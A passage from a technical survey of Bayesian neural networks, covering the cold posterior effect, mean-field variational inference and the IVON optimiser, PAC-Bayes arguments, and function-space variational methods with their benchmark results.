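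The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, which uses no human labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action in a game. On a set of simplified Atari games, scores averaged over 50 runs were clearly higher at lower temperatures. Q-learning has its own problems with the likelihood, because the training targets depend partly on the network's estimates.

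An independent Gaussian prior is convenient, but it may favour functions nobody would expect. Cheng and colleagues cite Fortuin and colleagues (2022), who used a sampler with small-batch gradients and found that heavier-tailed priors could improve predictions and weaken the cold posterior effect. The evidence on priors is mixed, though, since *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that data-dependent priors seem to reduce the effect in smaller models and increase it in larger ones.

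### Why mean-field VI benefits from cooling

These explanations all depend on something being wrong with the model. Odgers and colleagues removed that possibility by studying linear regression with the correct prior, the correct noise level and no augmentation. Cooling still helped mean-field VI, because without it the predictive variance is too large at inputs like the training data.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let Σ be the exact covariance matrix of the P weights, S the mean-field one, σ² the noise variance and α the prior precision. The exact posterior precision is Σ⁻¹ = XᵀX/σ² + αI, where the rows of X are the N training inputs. For any covariance matrix A, the predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is therefore

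(σ²/N) · [ Tr(Σ⁻¹A) − α Tr(A) ]

Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. When A = Σ, the first trace equals P. It also equals P when A = S, because each mean-field variance is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. Subtracting one average from the other gives

mean-field average − exact average = (σ²α/N) · [ Tr(Σ) − Tr(S) ]

The total weight variance under S is never larger than under Σ, so the difference is never negative. The excess variance in the predictions is the total variance that VI removes from the weights, multiplied by σ²α/N. In the ten-weight regression of Kurle and colleagues, VI removes 81.0 of total weight variance and σ²α/N is 0.001, which gives the excess of 0.081 found earlier.

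Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance, averaged over all P principal directions of the exact posterior, is always 1. Underestimates in many directions therefore force a large overestimate in a few. For example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the training inputs all lie along one diagonal line, and the data reduce the variance in that direction to 0.01. The table gives the ratios and the temperatures that would correct them.

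| Number of weights | Ratio along the data | Ratio in other directions | Best T along the data | Best T in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 50.5 |
| 1,024 | 91.2 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 1.10 |

With more weights, the best temperature for familiar inputs falls sharply. Odgers and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind 10,000 times with the same two numbers of weights. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions at T = 1 were almost the same as the prior's and scored far worse than the single best weight setting. Cooling too much was much less harmful than cooling too little, because a very cold approximation simply reduces to that single setting. This may be one reason practitioners can use very low temperatures without obvious damage.

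Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling to tempering as a correction for VI. Cooling a Gaussian posterior leaves its mean unchanged, whereas tempering weakens the prior and so moves the mean. If the likelihood is the problem, they recommend tempering.

Their evidence from neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks, each with two hidden layers, on noisy samples of a sine wave. The one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals around the data than the one with 16. They did not compare either with an exact posterior.

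### Seven inference methods across temperatures

If the approximation causes part of the effect, the effect's strength should depend on the inference method. Cheng and colleagues tested this without data augmentation, using convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They combined seven inference methods with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and lowered T from 1 to 10⁻⁷ in logarithmic steps. For each combination they chose the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size by validation accuracy, then averaged three runs.

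Three of the methods use Gaussians: Bayes by Backprop, IVON and a linearised Laplace approximation with no correlations. The other four train several networks together and add a force that keeps them apart, which acts on the weights in two of the methods and on the networks' outputs in the other two.

The choice of prior made almost no difference. Within any one method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature. The two mean-field methods predicted much better at low temperatures. The four methods with repulsion changed little with temperature, although those that repel outputs were slightly more sensitive. The Laplace approximation had good NLL but poor ECE.

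All seven methods used the same data and likelihood, so their different responses to temperature must come from the inference. The experiment also rules out augmentation as the cause of the cold posterior effect in mean-field VI. It is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, because a group of separate networks has no width around each member for temperature to change, and Wild and colleagues had found that repulsion between a few networks has little effect.

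Cooling didn't make mean-field VI competitive either. Bayes by Backprop and IVON were consistently the weakest methods even at their best temperatures, whereas the repulsive ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training. A single temperature changes the size of the variances but cannot add the missing correlations. Cheng and colleagues had a limited tuning budget and used one fixed scale for each prior, and they warn that structured or learned priors might behave differently. They recommend that practitioners choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then try other simple priors.

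### How IVON sets the width of the posterior

IVON's poor showing is surprising, because its developers had reported better results than ordinary training on much larger problems. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, by Shen, Daheim and colleagues, describes the algorithm. It minimises

λ · E_q[ average training loss ] + KL(q ‖ p)

over Gaussians without correlations. With the NLL as the loss and λ = N, the number of training examples, this is the negative ELBO. Shen and colleagues call λ the effective sample size. Setting it above N corresponds to a temperature of N/λ.

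Bayes by Backprop learns each weight's width by gradient descent. IVON calculates the width from an estimate h of how sharply the loss curves in the direction of that weight:

σ = 1 / √( λ (h + δ) )

Here δ is the weight decay. For each weight, the algorithm stores the mean m, a running average g of the gradient, and h. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw weights w = m + σε, as in Bayes by Backprop, and compute the gradient ĝ of the loss on a small batch at w.
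2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ (w − m) / σ².
3. Update the running averages. The new g is a blend of the old g and ĝ, and the new h is β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ plus a correction, ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ). The constant β₂ is very close to 1, typically 0.99999.
4. Move the mean by −α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate, after rescaling g to allow for its start at zero.
5. Recompute σ from the new h.

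The second step works because of the random perturbation. If the loss has slope s and curvature c at m, the gradient at w is s + c(w − m). Multiplying by (w − m)/σ² and averaging over draws of w removes the slope and leaves c. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, which could make the formula for σ meaningless. The correction in the third step prevents this by multiplying h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2, where x = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ). This factor is never less than one half.

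On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues used λ = N = 1,281,167 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. A weight with no effect on the loss has h = 0 and gets a posterior standard deviation σ of 0.125, the same as the prior's. At the initial curvature of 0.05, σ is 0.004. With δ fixed, multiplying λ by 100 would make both values of σ, and the prior's standard deviation, ten times smaller. Raising λ in IVON therefore cools the posterior in the sense of Wenzel and colleagues, rather than only tempering it.

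The starting value of h also affects how sharp the posterior is, though less visibly. After t steps, its coefficient in the running average is β₂ᵗ. For GPT-2, with 100,000 steps and β₂ = 0.99999, this is 37 per cent. For CIFAR-10, the published settings give 200,000 steps and a coefficient of 13.5 per cent. Since h started at 0.5 there, a network weight that the data leave undetermined would still have h ≈ 0.068 at the end of training. Its standard deviation would be about 0.017, compared with 0.316 under the prior. The prior maximises the ELBO for such a weight, so IVON can produce a much sharper distribution than the ELBO's optimum, even when λ = N.

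Shen and colleagues' own tests confirm that the starting value matters. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 reached 92.7 per cent accuracy with a starting value of 0.5 and 86.7 per cent with 0.01, but did no better than chance with 0.001. They chose the values for GPT-2 by a grid search on a smaller model.

### ImageNet and GPT-2 in 2024

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights on ImageNet. They compared IVON with SGD, the standard optimiser for such networks, and AdamW, which is more common for language models. For IVON, they averaged the predictions of 64 sampled networks.

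| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 sampled networks | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

Using the mean weights alone gives most of the improvement over SGD in accuracy and NLL. Shen and colleagues suggest that training with random perturbations leads to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. Averaging the sampled networks gives most of the improvement in calibration.

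Shen and colleagues trained three networks with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, where lower is better. IVON reached 17.9 against AdamW's 18.1 with 125 million weights, 14.1 against 14.5 with 355 million, and 12.6 against 13.0 with 773 million. The last difference is about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging over more than eight sampled networks reduced perplexity further. Shen and colleagues say IVON and AdamW need nearly identical resources for training, but in their timings IVON took 23 and 19 per cent longer on the two smaller language models, which they partly attribute to unoptimised code. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work without retuning them.

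A smaller comparison, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, shows the effect of changing the training algorithm while keeping the mean-field family. Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1 per cent accuracy, slightly below SGD, and an NLL of 0.289. IVON, which uses the same family, reached 92.7 per cent and 0.219. Some of the failures that earlier researchers blamed on independent weights were therefore failures of training. An ensemble of five IVON solutions reached 94.4 per cent and 0.179, against 93.6 per cent and 0.198 for five ordinary networks. But the IVON ensemble's ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.008 for a single IVON solution, possibly because averaging calibrated members made the predictions underconfident.

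Normalisation layers may explain part of the contrast with Cheng and colleagues. Shen and colleagues warn that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-18 contains, and they used a different kind of normalisation in their own ImageNet network. Cheng and colleagues also tried only two learning rates for IVON and selected settings on a small budget.

### Audio, speech and reasoning models in 2026

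Later researchers have used IVON mostly to adapt existing models. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a multimodal language model with 3 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The results below are averaged over ten runs and weighted by the number of questions.

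| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Share answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 0.157 | 0.87 | 3.8% |
| IVON, mean weights only | 81.0% | 0.112 | 0.67 | 16.6% |
| IVON, 8 sampled networks | 81.0% | 0.095 | 0.61 | 19.5% |

The last column measures selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer. It gives the largest share of questions the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate below 1 per cent. Even with IVON, that share was only a fifth.

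Nearly three quarters of the improvement in ECE came from the mean weights, before any averaging over the posterior. Chen set λ to 10⁷ for about 8,100 training questions, equivalent to a temperature of 0.0008 or counting each question about 1,200 times. With Chen's settings, each weight had an initial standard deviation of 0.01, whereas λ = N would have given about 0.35. Widening the distribution after training modestly improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy, so the trained distribution was somewhat too cold for calibration. Widening it further made both collapse.

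Abdennadher and Garner (2026), in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, kept λ = N and trained spiking networks to recognise spoken words. Units in these networks send a discrete pulse when their input crosses a threshold. A tiny change in a weight can switch a pulse on or off, so the loss has abrupt bends, which averaging over nearby weights should smooth. On a task with 35 spoken commands, accuracy rose from 77.0 to 79.9 per cent and ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.013. The variational runs also used smaller batches, no dropout and frozen normalisation statistics, so the posterior may not account for all of the gain.

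In reinforcement learning, the width can be used to vary a model's attempts at a problem. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, trained two language models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In such training, a model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail, so they sampled several networks from the IVON distribution to make the attempts differ more. Their best variant raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0 to 44.0 per cent for one model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for the other. They treat λ as an inverse temperature to tune, and give 10⁹ as a common value. The training set had only about 17,000 problems, so this value does not come from the number of examples.

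### Rescaling the uncertainty layer by layer

Predicting with 64 sampled networks requires 64 passes through the model. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace them with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every activation. For a single weight and input, assumed independent, the output variance is

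(Var(w) + E[w]²) · Var(x) + Var(w) · E[x]²

If a weight has mean 1 and variance 0.01, and its input has mean 2 and variance 0.04, their product has mean 2 and variance 0.0804. The method adds such terms as if they were independent. In a deep network they aren't, because the activations depend on the same earlier weights, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

To compensate, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variance by a separate factor before each key layer. They fit these factors by minimising the NLL on held-out data, keeping the weights and their variances fixed. The table gives their results for IVON-trained networks, with time measured relative to one ordinary sampled pass.

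| Method | Time | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.9–1.0 | 77.2% | 0.035 | 87.2% | 0.046 |
| Mean weights with temperature scaling | 0.9–1.0 | 77.2% | 0.013 | 87.2% | 0.028 |
| 4 sampled networks | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.016 | 87.5% | 0.020 |
| Rescaled variances | 2.6–2.9 | 77.5% | 0.014 | 88.1% | 0.019 |

On ImageNet, temperature scaling of the mean network's outputs, which needs no distribution over weights, achieved as good an ECE as the layer-by-layer method. The rescaled variances gave a slightly better NLL (0.86 against 0.88) but barely changed selective prediction. At 1 per cent error, the model could answer 23.8 per cent of the images, compared with 23.5. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, at 56.9 per cent against 51.9. The weight distribution therefore helps identify which answers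 to trust, but the benefit varies by task and would not show up in ECE alone.

### A small network where IVON failed

Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, tested IVON on a regression problem with 200 data points and a network of 83 weights. They searched a grid of learning rates, β₂ values and weight decays on one dataset, and only 26 of 160 settings fit the training data reasonably well. They ran the best setting on 20 new datasets for 500 steps each. IVON diverged on 14 of them and had a median NLL of 2.11 outside the training range on the other six. Their own method, which passes approximate messages through the network instead of following gradients, never diverged and had a median of 0.79 over all 20.

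The test favoured the rival method. The selected learning rate was 0.6, and the selected β₂ was 0.9999, the largest in the grid and a value at which Shen and colleagues warn that training can become unstable. Each step used all 200 points, so 500 passes over the data gave only 500 updates. After 500 updates at this β₂, the starting value still makes up 95 per cent of h, so IVON had too few steps to learn the curvature that sets its widths. On the dataset used for the search, IVON run for 2,000 steps did better than the rival method outside the training range, scoring −0.40 against 0.54. The failures still show that a setting that works on one small problem may diverge on another, and that success on ImageNet does not make IVON dependable on small datasets.

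### Judging a distribution by its own performance

The distributions in these studies are far from any exact posterior, partly by design. A possible defence is that q does not need to approximate a posterior at all, because its own predictions can justify it. PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise. In one standard form, for a loss between 0 and 1, the user fixes a prior p and a number λ before seeing the data. Then, with 95 per cent probability over the draw of N training examples, every distribution q satisfies

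E_q[test loss] ≤ E_q[training loss] + [ KL(q ‖ p) + 3 ] / λ + λ / (8N)

The exact posterior does not appear in this bound. For a given λ, minimising the right-hand side over q is the same as minimising λ · E_q[training loss] + KL(q ‖ p), which is IVON's objective with a different loss. The best λ is √(8N(KL + 3)) rather than N, and it exceeds N once the KL divergence is greater than about N/8. For distributions that have moved far from the prior, the bound is therefore tightest with cooling.

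*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* uses this idea to explain the cold posterior effect. For linearised networks, it derives a bound with a simple formula in λ. It also reports that, in both regression and classification, a related bound correlates with performance on new data for Laplace approximations of equal width in every direction.

The bound above is too weak to serve as a guarantee for large networks. At the best λ, the two added terms sum to 2√((KL + 3)/(8N)), which reaches 1 when the KL divergence is about 2N. Any loss between 0 and 1 then satisfies the bound automatically. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this would happen at a divergence of just 0.1 nats per weight. The bound also concerns the average loss of single networks drawn from q, whereas users average the networks' predictions. For a convex loss, the averaged prediction has a loss no higher than that average.

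Knoblauch and colleagues take the argument further in generalised variational inference. Their objective has the same form as Wild and colleagues', a loss plus a divergence from the prior, and the user chooses the loss, the divergence and the family of distributions. On this view, the mean-field restriction is part of the problem, so a mean-field solution is the intended answer and not an approximation to some other target. The reinforcement learning of Venkatkrishna and colleagues fits only this broader scheme, because its loss is not a likelihood and so does not define an ordinary posterior.

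The defence works for predictions that can be scored, but it gives up several things that a posterior provides. An objective with a reduced KL term can exceed the log evidence, so it is no longer a lower bound and cannot be used in the same way to compare models. If training counts each example 1,200 times, the width of the posterior does not measure how much the model has learned from the data. A width chosen for the best validation score depends on the validation data and the score as well as on the prior and the likelihood. In this respect it resembles temperature scaling, which is also tuned on validation data and is not usually described as giving a belief about the weights.

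Tuning the temperature on validation data is risky because those data usually resemble the training data. Odgers and colleagues tested this on real regression datasets, using 500 fixed basis functions so that they could compute the exact posterior. They looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance and 15 random splits of each dataset. The best temperature was always below 1 for test points like the training data, and always higher, often above 1, for points outside the training range. Tuning on familiar data would therefore sharpen the posterior even for unfamiliar inputs, where its predictions were often already too narrow.

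## Fitting the distribution over functions directly

Cooling weakens the KL term, but the term still compares distributions over weights, so it still penalises differences that affect no prediction. Several groups have rewritten the objective to compare distributions over functions instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed the objective that most of this work builds on, the functional ELBO:

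functional ELBO = E_q [ log p(D | f) ] − KL( q(f) ‖ p(f) )

This objective is still a data-fit term minus a penalty for departing from the prior. But the prior p(f) is now a distribution over functions, such as a Gaussian process that favours smooth or periodic curves, so no prior over the weights is needed. The approximation q(f) still comes from a network. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues search the same mean-field family as ordinary VI but use a different criterion to choose the best member.

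### Comparing random functions at a finite set of inputs

A function has a value at each of infinitely many inputs, so a distribution over functions has no density in the ordinary sense. Sun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is nevertheless the supremum (least upper bound) of ordinary divergences:

KL( q(f) ‖ p(f) ) = sup over finite sets X of KL( q(f_X) ‖ p(f_X) )

Here f_X is the list of the function's values at the inputs in X, which are called measurement points. Adding a point can never lower the divergence.

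Nobody can check every finite set of inputs, so they first used a second optimiser to search for the set with the largest divergence. The resulting networks generalised poorly. The divergence is usually largest near the training data, where the data constrain the function most, so nothing in training made the networks follow the prior elsewhere. They then switched to random sets that mix training inputs with points from the region where the network will make predictions.

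Even for one set, the density of a network's outputs has no formula. Training needs only the gradient of the divergence, however, which is the average of

(∂f_X/∂φ) · [ ∇ log q(f_X) − ∇ log p(f_X) ]

where φ stands for the means and variances of the weights. Backpropagation supplies the first factor, and a Gaussian process has a formula for ∇ log p. For ∇ log q, Sun and colleagues use the spectral Stein gradient estimator, which expands the unknown gradient in a set of basis functions and estimates each coefficient from sampled outputs.

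If X contains every training input, the objective has a simple meaning:

objective = log p(D) − KL( q(f_X) ‖ p(f_X | D) )

Maximising the objective then brings q as close as possible to the exact function posterior at the measurement points. In practice, each step uses a small batch of training inputs, and Sun and colleagues weight the KL term by one over the batch size rather than one over the dataset size. On their largest regression problem, with about 193,000 training points and 500 per batch, this gives the KL term almost 390 times the weight it has in the formula, which is the opposite of cooling. They justify the larger weight by arguing that a finite set of measurement points underestimates the full divergence.

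### How the measurement points decide the result

In the regression with ten redundant weights, a function-space objective cannot make a mean-field Gaussian match the exact output variance at every input. The exact variance is 0.0099 at the training input and 1 at the input with five entries of +1 and five of −1, but a mean-field Gaussian has the same variance at both.

Suppose the measurement points are the training input and possibly some others of the same length, all at right angles to one another. The exact precision is 101 at the training input and 1 at each of the others. The best mean-field variance is the reciprocal of the average precision over the measured inputs:

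| Measurement points | Output variance of the best mean-field fit |
|---|---|
| Training input only | 0.0099 |
| Training input and the input with mixed signs | 0.0196 |
| Ten inputs at right angles | 0.0909 |

Measuring the function error only at the training input gives exact predictions there but a variance about 100 times too small at the other input. With ten points, the function values determine all ten weights, so the function error equals the weight error and the result is the same as ordinary VI's. The new objective lets the user choose where a mean-field approximation will be accurate, but cannot make it accurate everywhere.

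### Results with Gaussian process priors

Sun and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 units on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, using a Gaussian process prior that favours periodic functions. Its predictions continued the wave beyond the data and nearly matched those of the exact Gaussian process, but slightly underestimated the uncertainty. Bayes by Backprop could not fit the training points. With its KL term multiplied by 0.001, it fitted them but did not extrapolate sensibly.

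Function-space VI had the best test log-likelihood on three of five small regression datasets, but it did worse than both weight-space methods on the wine data. Its advantage was clearest with larger networks. The table gives average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) on a robot-arm motion dataset.

| Hidden layers × units | Bayes by Backprop | Function-space VI | Sparse Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
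| 1 × 100 | 1.082 | 1.112 | 1.241 |
| 2 × 100 | 1.191 | 1.151 | 1.241 |
| 5 × 500 | −0.279 | 1.144 | 1.241 |

The weight-space method collapsed in the largest network, as work on wide mean-field networks suggests it would. Function-space VI did not collapse, because its prior does not change with network size. But the sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data through a limited number of reference inputs, outperformed both.

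The same pattern appeared in six bandit problems, where a model observes only the rewards of the actions it chooses. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action, reported here as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. Function-space networks had an average regret of 40.9% to 45.0%, depending on their size, compared with 52.7% for Bayes by Backprop with 50 units and 66.2% with 500. The Gaussian process that supplied the prior, used on its own, and Monte Carlo dropout both scored 41.7%.

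### Two families of functions that never overlap

The divergence in this objective is often infinite. Suppose that q produces only straight lines, a + bx, while the prior produces parabolas, a + bx + cx², with a Gaussian distribution for each coefficient. At any two inputs, both can produce every pair of values, and the divergence is finite. At the inputs 0, 1 and 2, every straight line satisfies

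f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 0

For a parabola the left side equals 2c, and the prior gives zero probability to c being exactly zero. So q puts all its probability on an event with zero prior probability, and the KL divergence is infinite.

A network with P weights has the same problem under a typical Gaussian process prior. Its outputs at more than P inputs lie on a surface of at most P dimensions, to which the prior gives zero probability. Burt and colleagues showed that the problem also arises when the prior comes from a network with a different architecture. For example, ReLU networks produce piecewise linear functions, which tanh networks almost never do.

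Sun and colleagues acknowledged that the divergence might be infinite. They compared their method to generative adversarial networks, in which limiting the power of one network makes an otherwise useless objective work. Using a fixed number of measurement points limits their method in a similar way. They also added a little Gaussian noise to the outputs of both distributions to keep the computation stable. But more measurement points do not bring the estimate closer to a correct value, because no finite correct value exists.

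### A prior from the same network

Rudner and colleagues avoid the infinity by taking their prior over functions from a Gaussian prior on the weights, passed through the same network. The function error then cannot exceed the weight error, which is finite.

To compute the divergence, they replace the network with its linear approximation around the mean weights m:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x; m)(w − m)

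J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance S, the outputs of the linear model are Gaussian with covariance J S Jᵀ, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed-form expression. At each training step, Rudner and colleagues draw several random sets of inputs, called context points, and use the largest of the resulting divergences. They treat only the last layer exactly and represent the randomness of all the earlier layers by a single sample. They use the linear model only to estimate the KL term and make predictions with the original network.

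The approximation is good when the weight variances are small, as they point out, but a prior usually has large ones. With a zero-mean prior, the linear model can be very poor. At all-zero weights, only the output bias has a first-order effect on the output of a plain tanh or ReLU network, so the linearised prior contains only constant functions. The guarantee of a finite divergence also no longer strictly applies, because it requires both weight distributions to be mapped through the same function, and the method linearises the network around a different point for each.

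This method works with large image classifiers, unlike earlier function-space methods. The table compares it with other methods on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. "Detection" is the probability that the model is more uncertain about a random image from another dataset than about a random image from its own test set, where 0.5 is chance. The other dataset contains handwritten digits for FashionMNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

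| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | ECE | Detection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 0.037 | 0.870 | 93.2% | 0.043 | 0.947 |
| Mean-field VI | 91.0% | 0.038 | 0.931 | 90.0% | 0.040 | 0.921 |
| Function-space VI, single-colour context images | 93.1% | 0.012 | 0.962 | 93.4% | 0.034 | 0.948 |
| Function-space VI, real context images | 93.5% | 0.010 | 0.998 | 93.6% | 0.026 | 0.981 |
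| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 0.019 | 0.892 | 95.1% | 0.019 | 0.980 |

The real context images were Japanese characters for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10. They are extra unlabelled data, and the training objective rewards the network for being uncertain about them. Without them, the method detected house numbers no better than ordinary training, but it still beat mean-field VI on every measure.

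### Diagnosing eye disease

Rudner and colleagues also tested the method on detecting sight-threatening diabetic damage in retina scans. They trained the models on American patients and tested them on other American patients and on Indian patients, whose clinics used different cameras. The scans with each model's most uncertain predictions are referred to a doctor, and the model is scored on the rest. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in per cent, that a diseased scan receives a higher predicted risk than a healthy one.

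| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Mean-field VI | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Function-space VI | 88.5 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |

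On American patients, function-space VI was clearly better than mean-field VI and clearly worse than dropout. On Indian patients, its score fell as it referred more scans, so it was confident about many scans that it ranked wrongly. Mean-field VI scored lowest on the American patients, but it was the only one of these methods that still ranked the Indian scans well after heavy referral. With 70 per cent of scans referred, its accuracy on the rest was also higher, at 92.7 per cent against 89.8. Rudner and colleagues write that only dropout outperformed their method, but their own detailed results for the Indian patients contradict this.

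### Noise that grows with the number of points

With a prior induced by weights, the user must again express beliefs through weights, which function-space methods were meant to avoid. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps Gaussian process priors and changes the divergence instead. It linearises the network so that q is also Gaussian, and uses a regularised KL divergence that is finite for any two Gaussian distributions over functions. To estimate this divergence from M random measurement points, it adds γM to every output variance under both distributions and applies the ordinary Gaussian KL formula.

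The factor M is what keeps the result finite. Consider a pattern of variation that the prior contains but the network cannot produce, such as the curvature in the parabola example, and let λ be its prior variance. If s is the noise variance, M points contribute roughly

½ [ ln(1 + λM/s) − 1 ]

nats to the divergence when λM is much larger than s. With λ = 1 and fixed noise of s = 0.01, the contribution is 4.1 nats for 100 points and 6.4 for 10,000, and it keeps growing. With s = γM, the M cancels. At the value that Cinquin and Bamler use, γ = 10⁻¹⁰, each such pattern contributes about 11 nats, however many points the user measures. Patterns with a prior variance far below γ contribute almost nothing, so the total stays finite. A larger γ therefore weakens the prior.

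They also cite a proof that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. But the bound contains a factor of 1/γ³, which is 10³⁰ at their setting, so it is too loose to be useful in practice. The evidence for convergence comes from their experiments, where the estimate settled quickly except with priors over very rough functions.

Cinquin and Bamler ranked six methods by test log-likelihood on 11 regression datasets, counting overlapping error bars as ties. Their method had an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for Sun and colleagues' method, 2.7 for Rudner and colleagues' and 3.5 for mean-field VI. Their method gained most from its prior when data were scarce. For example, they modelled currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys, using a prior that encodes the physics of fluids. Their method's log-likelihood was −6.6, compared with −22.7 for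 Rudner and colleagues' method. An exact Gaussian process scored −0.5, so the network's predictions were worse than those from the prior and the data alone.

The choice of measurement points also mattered in classification. On FashionMNIST, using Japanese characters instead of random images raised the accuracy of detecting handwritten digits from 85.3 to 99.7 per cent. However, ECE on ordinary test images rose from 0.020 to 0.042, and log-likelihood fell from −0.260 to −0.294. Mean-field VI had the best ECE, 0.010, but its detection accuracy was only 80.5 per cent.

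### Replacing the KL divergence with a distance

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, drop the KL divergence altogether. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one must move draws from one distribution to turn them into draws from the other. For two Gaussians over a single number, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, its square is

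W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

A standard deviation of zero makes the KL divergence infinite but causes no trouble here. A similar formula covers Gaussian distributions over functions.

This approach also does without a distribution over weights. A network with a single setting of its weights provides the mean function, and a sparse Gaussian process provides the variance. The uncertainty therefore does not depend on what a mean-field distribution can express, and in the toy examples it increased between clusters of data.

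With a Wasserstein penalty, however, the best q is not the Bayesian posterior, even when the family contains it. For one unknown number with prior variance 1 and ten observations with noise variance 0.1 that average zero, the exact posterior variance is 0.0099, which the ordinary ELBO recovers. Minimising the negative log-likelihood plus the Wasserstein distance gives a variance of 0.0001, and using the squared distance gives 0.0004. Unlike the KL divergence, the distance also depends on the units of the output, so rescaling the data changes the balance between fit and prior. Wild and colleagues accept from the start that their target is not the Bayesian posterior, as generalised variational inference allows.

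Wild and colleagues' method often predicted well. Among eight methods on nine regression datasets, it had the best average rank, 2.06, and the best score on four datasets. On FashionMNIST it reached 93.3 per cent accuracy and an NLL of 0.250, against 91.2 per cent and 0.343 for mean-field VI. On CIFAR-10 it had the highest accuracy of six methods, 83.8 per cent, but its score for detecting house numbers was 0.618, against 0.809 for ordinary training. Wild and colleagues call this competitive, but that overstates the result, since 0.618 is closer to chance than to 0.809.

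*Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) replaces the fitted Gaussian with samples. It treats the function posterior as the long-run distribution of a Langevin diffusion, a random process that drifts towards functions that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The method simulates only the M components with the most variance under the prior. It then draws the rest of each function from the prior, given those components, which assumes that the data contain no further information about the rest. For data with Gaussian noise, this gives a standard sparse Gaussian process. For other likelihoods, the samples need not follow a Gaussian. The paper proves that they come close to the best possible M-dimensional approximation if the negative log-likelihood is convex and has a bounded slope, as in logistic classification. Computation grows with M³ + JM²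 for J samples. But the model is a Gaussian process with no network, so the method is more useful as a reference for function-space methods than as a way to train a BNN.

### Are these methods closer to the exact posterior?

Higher test scores do not answer this question. Cinquin and Bamler could run exact Gaussian processes on five of their regression datasets, with these average test log-likelihoods:

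| Dataset | Exact Gaussian process | Mean-field VI | Sun and colleagues | Cinquin and Bamler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −1.59 | −1.31 | −0.57 | −0.73 |
| Concrete | −2.10 | −1.35 | −0.39 | −0.46 |
| Energy | −0.21 | −0.93 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Wine | −1.22 | −1.25 | −1.22 | −1.29 |
| Yacht | −0.91 | −1.64 | 0.55 | 1.06 |

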